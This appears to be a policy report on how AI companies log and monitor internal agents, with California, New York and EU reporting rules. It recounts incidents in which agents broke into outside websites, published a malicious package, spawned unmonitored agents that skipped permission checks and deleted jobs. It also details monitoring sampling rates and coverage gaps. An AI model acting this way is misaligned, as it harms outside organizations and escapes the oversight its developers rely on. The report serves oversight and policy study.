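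The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts from the agents on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They recovered deleted pages from the wiki's public edit history. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Names are weak evidence, since anyone can choose one. The timing was a better clue, because the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

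This case may be better evidence of what OpenAI chose to publish than of what it knew. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the activity. It said it had not disclosed the case because it was similar to others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

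A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported outside data that linked OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times.

Website owners' logs give an AI company a second source of information about incidents, but the company can't use capture-recapture to estimate the total number from the two lists. The lists aren't independent, because outsiders mostly find cases that leave public traces, and their reports prompt the company to look for similar ones.

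Some cases also begin outside the company. OpenAI described a test by Irregular, an outside evaluator, in which a configuration error gave an OpenAI model internet access and the model broke into a real website. Irregular investigated the case and paused its evaluations. Even with a complete list of its internal deployments, OpenAI could miss a session on another organization's computers.

### What OpenAI is changing

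OpenAI's plans cover most of the weaknesses that the July incident exposed:

| Weakness | OpenAI's response | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Many workloads shared a credential | Remove the credential, then the package server, from the research environment | Done in July |
| Different research environments had different monitoring | Set a common minimum for monitoring identities, networks and administrative actions | Under way in August |
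| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning during these evaluations | Monitor reasoning and actions wherever a model has tools | Covered all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic by October |
| Staff had no quick way to stop evaluations across the company | Build a tool that halts them by workload, agent or evaluation type | In development in August |
| Warnings did not reach the right people | Define severity levels, the teams that must respond, and who can stop or restart a run | Being added to the incident plan in August |

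The third row concerns the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI already monitored this reasoning in most of its internal coding agents. The change in the first row removes a weakness without adding a replacement, and OpenAI's plan does not mention a separate credential for each session.

OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is better than the one the on-call staff seem to have followed on June 27. The alert that day was genuine, so if OpenAI had rated it serious enough, staff would have had to pause the evaluation even though they recognized it.

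The amount of work the rule creates depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose a company has 2 billion runs a year and its monitor wrongly flags one in a million. Staff would receive five or six false alarms a day. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, they would receive about 55 a day, and checking each for half an hour would take about 27 hours of work. The company would then have to hire more people or pause many harmless runs, or staff would start dismissing alerts too quickly.

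OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had tuned its monitors to recognize this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so this result may overstate how well they would catch the next one. The monitoring may also become less effective. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own tests found that the chain of thought of its newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about misbehavior.

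### Critics of the response

Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised that OpenAI had only recently started monitoring an agent's full sequence of actions. He told Scientific American that such monitoring should be standard. Judging each step alone can miss a problem visible only in the sequence. For example, reading a file, saving a note and opening a web page may each be normal, but together they could amount to leaking the file.

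Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later, and METR praised the access it was given to staff and transcripts.

Others thought the outside review was too narrow. OpenAI set the review's conditions, and the researchers had only a few days at its offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these conditions made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that reviewers who depend on a company for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

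The review's narrow scope limits what it shows about who knew what. It began on July 7, so it left out the May warning, the June 27 decision and the July 5 response, and it ended before the July 19 alert. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew on those dates still comes mainly from the company. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals should have led to a faster response, which makes its account more believable but doesn't explain who decided what, or why.

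Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, objected to relying on voluntary disclosure and wants the law to require companies to make such incidents public.

OpenAI may now be finding problems sooner, but the evidence is weak. It published the fraudulent grader case within ten days of the event, whereas it took more than two months just to discover the cryptocurrency payment. That is only one quick discovery, and a case that the monitors missed in October would not be on the list yet.

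## What AI companies log about their internal agents

OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach to one of its own agents because it had kept a record of the session. AI companies also run agents for their own staff, who use them to write code, analyze safety tests and help train new models. To know what those agents did, a company has to log their sessions, storing what each agent received, wrote and did.

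Logging is different from monitoring, in which a person, or more often a second AI model, reads the logs and flags anything worrying. A company can log a session without monitoring it. The figures OpenAI and Anthropic have published are mainly about monitoring, so they show less about how much activity is never logged.

### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. Shapiro (2026), in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, reports that a monitoring model receives the full record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning and every tool use, and rates the session's severity within 30 minutes of its end. In about five months the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions and sent roughly 1,000 to staff, many of them deliberate tests.

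Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly from custom or local setups. That could still be as many as 50,000 sessions if the monitor covered 50 million and the missing ones were of similar size.

The figure also covers only coding agents, so it could have been correct in July without including the evaluation whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

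Anthropic's staff use Claude through coding agents and the company's API, and some can use models that the public can't. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model it offered outside the company at the time. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

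Anthropic's monitors read some kinds of internal traffic in full and only a sample of others. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the rates, which apply to "most internal users":

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
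| Tool calls that might have a significant effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The categories overlap, so the rates can't be added together. Anthropic leaves some non-coding uses out of its monitoring, but says it logs most of that traffic. Researchers read about 50 sessions a week themselves. Like OpenAI's monitor, Anthropic's work after the fact, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a time limit like OpenAI's 30 minutes.

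A monitor that samples few requests can still catch part of a long session. If it reads a random 0.2% of requests, it has a 2% chance of reading at least one request from a 10-request session and a 33% chance for a 200-request session (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). An agent's later prompts also tend to repeat what happened earlier in the session, so one request can reveal much of what came before. This probably explains why about half of the text from common agent software reaches the prompt-and-output monitor at some point, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, although the highest sampling rate is 25%.

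In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic said it had since extended its monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Google DeepMind has not published comparable figures. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have published information about this kind of monitoring. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google DeepMind logs as much as those two companies do.

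### Two gaps in Anthropic's records

An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were not monitored. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but, according to ai.rud.is, can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

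The other gap was much larger. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Claude had about 133 million exchanges with it while its filters for biological weapons were off. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. Anthropic had kept the conversations, and when it searched them later, it found no concerning misuse. But *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's February 2026 risk report had not considered this traffic. If Anthropic had calculated its monitoring coverage for the February report, it would probably have left the contractors out of the total as well.

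### Finding the total

A coverage rate is the share of a company's total activity that it logs or monitors. If the company takes that total from its own logs, the total leaves out unlogged sessions and the rate looks better than it is. OpenAI does not seem to have explained how it measured the total behind its 0.1%.

An AI company can get a total from elsewhere, because its models need expensive computers to run. Suppose a company's monitor read 99% of the agent sessions in its logs for October. The company then compares the logs with its computing bill:

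| Use of processors in October | Processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Running models for internal use, according to the bill | 1,000,000 |
| Matched to logged sessions | 800,000 |
| Matched to sessions the monitor read | 792,000 |
| No matching log | 200,000 |

The bill can't show whether the processors were running agents or were switched on but idle during the unmatched 200,000 hours. The monitor covered only 79% of the activity if agents were running for all of those hours, and 99% if the processors were idle.

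Records of access to model weights can narrow this down. A server has to load a model's weights before it can run the model, so these records provide a list of deployments that doesn't depend on anyone declaring them. Suppose 50 groups of servers loaded weights in October, but only 46 of them appear in the logs. The company checks the other four and finds:

- two idle test groups, which used 100,000 hours;
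- an evaluation that kept its logs in a separate place, which used 60,000;
- a researcher's own setup with no logs, which used 40,000.

Without the idle servers, the total is 900,000 hours. The company logged 860,000 of them (96%) and monitored 792,000 (88%). It can now report both rates and knows which researcher to contact.

Unlike the other two sources, network records show which machines sent requests to the researcher's servers. They can also reveal staff who use another company's model, which requires none of their employer's processors or weights.

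All three sources have limits. A computing bill may not separate running a model from training it, and some training consists of running agents on millions of practice tasks, so the company has to decide whether to count those agents. Weight records won't show a copy made before the records began. Network records can miss what an agent does on a partner's computers. A server can handle thousands of sessions at once, so a full list of deployments doesn't give the number of sessions.

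Anthropic already has much of what it would need to count the AI models and agents it runs. Its security measures include requiring two people to approve access to model weights, blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and keeping more detailed records of what happens on each machine. It adopted these measures mainly to prevent theft and break-ins, and doesn't seem to have published a count based on them.

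### Anthropic's search of past evaluations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, and Anthropic reported on a much wider one in September:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during an evaluation |
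| April | The earliest of three further incidents, involving other Claude models |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 24 | It identifies the three later incidents |
| July 27 | It notifies the affected organizations it can reach |
| August | It finds records that the first search missed, and with them the January incident |
| September 9 | It reports the results of a search of about 481 million records |

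In all four incidents, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake in environments built by Irregular, the outside evaluator, had left the connection open.

The first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents occurred in six of them, about one run in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records after the fact. Sampling can easily miss something so rare. A review of a random 1% of runs would have about a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs now known to have involved a break-in.

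Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant runs, but the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic had searched everything on its list, but the list was incomplete. The company noticed the missing runs while gathering records for METR, which was going to review the incidents.

For the wider search, Anthropic stopped trying to guess which runs had internet access. It included records from training, from evaluations unrelated to hacking and from agents that other agents had started. Software flagged 9.2 million records, about 2% of the total, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

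The search found all four cases again, which is reassuring, but four are too few to estimate how many it might miss, and its designers already knew what those cases looked like. It also could not find anything in a run that left no record.

The records let Anthropic reconstruct the incidents in detail. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data.

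The records were less useful for explaining why the models did this. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that the real systems were part of the simulation, so in July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed this. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded in September that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April because nobody had searched the records that held the evidence. The January incident took about seven months to find. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, The Next Web calls Anthropic's account a demonstration of "how expensive knowing is" and doubts that many other developers could run a search that large.

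If Anthropic had deleted its evaluation records after 90 days, it would have lost its records of the January run long before August. It probably couldn't have relied on the victims to report the break-ins either, because the two organizations it reached in July had not noticed anything.

### The argument for logging all internal use

Before any of these incidents happened, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called for recording everything. His *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, published in April 2025, argued that AI companies were using powerful unreleased models for important work, such as writing security-critical code, largely without monitoring what the models did. A model that helps write the code meant to contain it could weaken that code.

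Adler thinks AI companies are more like laboratories that study dangerous germs than like carmakers. A carmaker can test a faulty prototype on its own grounds without endangering people outside, but a germ may escape from a laboratory. At a minimum, he wants companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyze the logs and follow up on anything concerning. He expects that they will soon also need systems that can intervene while an agent is working.

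The incidents of 2026 support Adler's premise, since models that developers were still testing harmed outsiders. The incidents also show that "all internal use" has to include evaluations and training as well as the agents employees use every day. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved in the direction Adler wanted. OpenAI's monitor had been running for about five months in March 2026, so it probably started in late 2025.

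Storing every log costs much less than having a model read them all. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and each leaves one megabyte of records. A year of records would take up 365 terabytes and cost about $7,300 a month to store at $20 per terabyte per month. If a monitoring model cost 10 cents per session, reading every session would cost $100,000 a day. A company could reasonably log everything and have the model read only a sample, as long as it keeps the rest in case it needs to search them later.

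Logs have other uses that help justify their cost. *The commercial case for monitoring every trajectory* suggests that a company that learns of a new security flaw could search all its past sessions to see whether the flaw had affected it.

**Staff privacy** is a harder objection to dismiss. An employee may ask an agent to help with a complaint about a manager or a request for medical leave. *The commercial case for monitoring every trajectory* also proposes using the records to tell employees when their work is departing from the company's strategy, and to check whether executives follow it. Many employees would object to that. Anthropic's long-term goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to log all critical AI development and use AI to look for concerning behavior by both people and models.

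OpenAI says it designed its monitor to reveal problems only in narrowly defined ways. A company could go further by keeping inventory data separate from session content. It could record the model, start time, agent ID and responsible person for every session, and let staff open the content only after an alert or with a second person's approval. A monitoring model would still have to read the content to raise the alert, but a manager would not.

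Logging is most likely to slow research when researchers use custom setups. Reading a log afterward doesn't slow an agent down, but a researcher who builds a new tool may have to spend time connecting it to the logging system. The company could avoid much of this work by recording requests on the servers that run its models, whichever tool sends them, though that log would omit some of what the tool does with the model's answers.

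Poor oversight can also slow research. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in July and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built better monitoring and containment. An afternoon spent connecting a tool to a log is a much shorter delay.

### What the companies have not published

No AI company seems to have published a full count of its internal deployments or of the agents its staff run. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists all Claude models in order of release, but the list does not count deployments.

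The published rates are also hard to combine. Anthropic gives a rate for each kind of traffic but not the volume of each, so readers can't calculate the overall share of traffic that its monitors read. OpenAI gives an overall share for its coding agents but no exact total. Neither company seems to have said how many employees or setups its logs leave out, or how long it keeps records of internal use.

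Outsiders may not know that a model is in use. Anthropic's staff had used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*.

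## What the law makes AI companies report about internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves what to publish about their internal agents. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report to the state on the risks of internal use. New York will do the same from January 2027, and an EU code of practice also addresses internal use. Under all three, companies must assess risks but don't have to list their internal deployments.

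### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

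SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which means roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets three main duties concerning internal use:

- A company must publish a framework that describes how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models".
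- The framework must also cover how the company reviews risks when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- Every three months, the company must summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" for the state's Office of Emergency Services. It can set a different reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing.

The words "any assessment" limit what the state learns. If a company never assessed a deployment because nobody responsible knew about it, the company has nothing to summarize. A filing could describe five models in depth and omit a sixth, and the office would have no way to tell.

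The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to send a required document, doesn't follow its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But false statements are exempt if they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that wrongly says it monitors all its internal agents because it doesn't know about some of them may therefore have a defense, so the law gives it little reason to look for them.

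Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it and state whether it was linked to internal use. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless an evaluation was designed to elicit that behavior. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it was of the fourth kind. OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was meant to elicit hacking, though the attorney general could reply that it was not meant to elicit an escape.

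An earlier version of the bill was stricter. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. They took risk assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, in which auditors could have compared a company's assessments with its computing records.

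### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so no company has to file anything under it yet. The amendments brought it close to California's law, and the provisions on internal use are nearly identical. One difference is that in New York, a company needs the state's agreement to report less often than every three months.

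New York adds a register of developers. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but it doesn't have to name any models. The company must renew it every two years or after a material change.

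That could change without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that runs the register, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department of Financial Services' rulemaking authority as broad. The department could probably ask for a list of internally used models. It also supervises banks, so its staff should know what a model inventory looks like.

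### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models on July 10, 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to meet their AI Act duties, which began on August 2, 2025. The Act, as adopted in 2024, let the European Commission fine providers of these models from August 2, 2026.

Signatories must assess the systemic risks of their most capable models "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They must also write a Model Report that describes how they use the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", and which versions are "made available on the market and/or used".

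Those last words come closer to requiring an inventory than anything in the two state laws. But a list of one model's versions doesn't show where each version runs or which agents depend on it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also point out that a company must submit the detailed report only when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the regulator mainly receives a general description of safety processes and reports of any serious incidents.

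| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, for the duties it helps companies meet |
| Reports on internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | Uses and versions of each model in a Model Report |
| Must the company list its internal deployments? | No | No, but the company must register itself | No |
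| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

### Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment

The Code matters for internal models only if the AI Act applies to them, which the Act doesn't make clear. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reviews the arguments on both sides and calls it an open question.

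There is a fairly strong case that the Act covers AI systems used internally. It applies to a developer that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". It also applies to organizations in the EU that use an AI system, and to those elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. If an American company's staff in Dublin use its internal coding agent, the Act probably applies. It may also apply if only the San Francisco office runs the agent and the Dublin office uses the results.

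It is harder to tell whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Those who argue that internal models are covered rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under that recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. An internal agent would normally count as a system because it has tools and permissions as well as a model.

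Recital 97 also supports the other side. It exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A bot that checks staff expenses might be exempt, but an agent that writes training code for the company's next commercial model probably wouldn't be, because the product depends on its work. Pistillo notes that the Commission's guidelines list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market, which suggests that at least some internal use counts.

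A company could also argue that its agents are doing research. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. A general agent that also does other work has more than one purpose, and the Act's separate exemption for product-oriented research ends once the company puts the system into service.

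The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals rules, which define it as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it, but not an agent that speeds up the development of commercial models.

The law seems to cover most internal agents, though the case is weaker for models than for systems. Recital 97 supports both sides, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Whichever interpretation prevails, a company that wants to claim an exemption needs an inventory showing what each deployment is for, who uses it and where.

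### Three kinds of system that could escape

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the two state laws and a proposed US federal law, and found three gaps that could let internal systems avoid oversight.

Neither California nor New York defines "extensively", so it is unclear which internal uses their laws cover. Suppose 30 researchers use an unreleased model to write training data for its successor. The company calls this an experiment and never formally decides to use the model extensively, so it doesn't carry out the review that should accompany that decision. Yet the model may influence the company's next product more than a chatbot that every employee uses to draft emails would.

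**An assessment can become outdated as the system changes.** Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. The company decides which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. An agent that could only read code in January might be able to edit it by February and start training runs by March. If the company treats each step as minor, the state may still have only the January assessment.

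Regulators lack information about models that only employees use, because these models get no customer complaints, outside tests or press reviews. Suppose a company trains a model to design its computer chips and never sells access to it. California has no register of developers, and New York's will name the company but not the model. The proposed federal law would let the Department of Energy demand code and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask.

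An employee could alert the state, but SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from its protections. An engineer who finds an unlisted deployment might have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

Kwon and Casper discuss two ways to clarify which systems the duties cover. Legislators could base the duties on what a system does, such as whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, or on how much computing power it has used. Regulators would find it hard to verify a company's description of what a system does. A computing threshold is easier to check but may include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. The threshold looks more useful for finding unlisted deployments because a regulator could compare the company's report with its computing bill.

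### What companies could disclose

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A company could answer some of them from its policies and test results. For others, it would need an inventory or complete logs:

| Category | Answerable from policies and test results | Needs a working inventory or complete logs |
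|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones | How each internal model relates to the public ones; the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models |
| Usage | None | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company tested its safeguards; scores on tests for misaligned behavior | Which safeguards apply to which models |
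| Governance | Banned uses; staff policies; which behaviors the company monitors and how it would respond; how it updates its practices | Who has access to the models |

Even the middle column covers only the models the company knows about. The right-hand column is more sensitive to omissions. Suppose a company records 800,000 processor-hours of internal use in a month, including 240,000 on internally deployed models, and so reports a share of 30%. If an unlisted research deployment used another 200,000 hours, the true share is 440,000 out of 1,000,000, or 44%.

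Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active internal deployments and how long each had been running, but gave both a lower priority. They would first ask which behaviors a company monitors, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much of the training process experts review.

That ranking probably undervalues the count. A company that doesn't know how many agents it has can truthfully say that it monitors them, but it can't say what share it monitors. Charnock and colleagues expect much of the initial cost of reporting to come from building an inventory and reconciling its entries. After that, reporting the total would take almost no extra work.

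### Which models count as internal

Researchers usually define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company as internally deployed, even if the public can also use it. These tasks include AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure.

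Suppose a company's staff use eight of its models:

| Models | Number in use | Counted if only staff can use the model | Counted by Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, for AI research | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unreleased, for answering sales questions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Public, for AI research | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Public, for office work | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The usual definition can also give a higher number, because it refers to systems. Kwon and Casper, who use it, give the example of the public product Claude Code connected to Anthropic's private code. If a public model with special internal tools counts as a separate system, the four public research models could also count, making the total seven.

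SB 53 refers simply to "internal use" of a company's frontier models, so it could cover all eight if each is large enough. Listing all eight is the best starting point for an inventory, because the company can then mark which are unreleased and which do privileged work, and produce any of these totals. If it lists only the three unreleased models, it can't work out the other totals later.

### Trade secrets, security and burden

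Companies have reasonable objections to disclosing all this. The share of computing used for internal research could reveal a company's strategy, and a sudden rise might push competitors to hurry. Details of monitoring could help someone evade it. A list of where unreleased models run would help a thief find them.

Charnock and colleagues propose publishing general summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. California law already supports part of this arrangement by exempting the internal-use summaries from public records requests and limiting access to officials who need to know the contents. A basic list of deployments, with owners and start dates, would reveal less than many other items in the proposal. To reduce the risk of theft, a company could send the regulator only the totals and let inspectors read the full list at its offices.

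The burden seems manageable. If 400 deployment owners each spent 15 minutes a quarter confirming an entry, the work would take 100 hours a quarter. The company needs the list anyway for its own use, as OpenAI found when it overlooked a running checkpoint during its July shutdown.

A more serious weakness of confidential reports is that outsiders can't notice what is missing from them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators can later hold them to what they wrote. That may deter lies, but it won't reveal a deployment the company has forgotten. To find one, regulators would need the staff and authority to compare a filing with computing bills or access records. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

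### What companies have filed so far

California has an online portal for submitting the summaries, but Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which describes it, doesn't say how many have been filed or by which companies. A company on the normal schedule should have sent about three by December 2026, but the public can't confirm that because the summaries are confidential.

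No regulator seems to have announced that it has checked an internal-use summary against a company's records. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but not the summaries. The office's first annual report, due from January 1, 2027, will cover only incidents. New York's first annual report is due a year later.

The closest thing to an outside check has been voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a report published in May 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR found that the companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, as Pistillo notes. This access helps evaluators judge what the best models can do, but it can't show how many other deployments a company is running.
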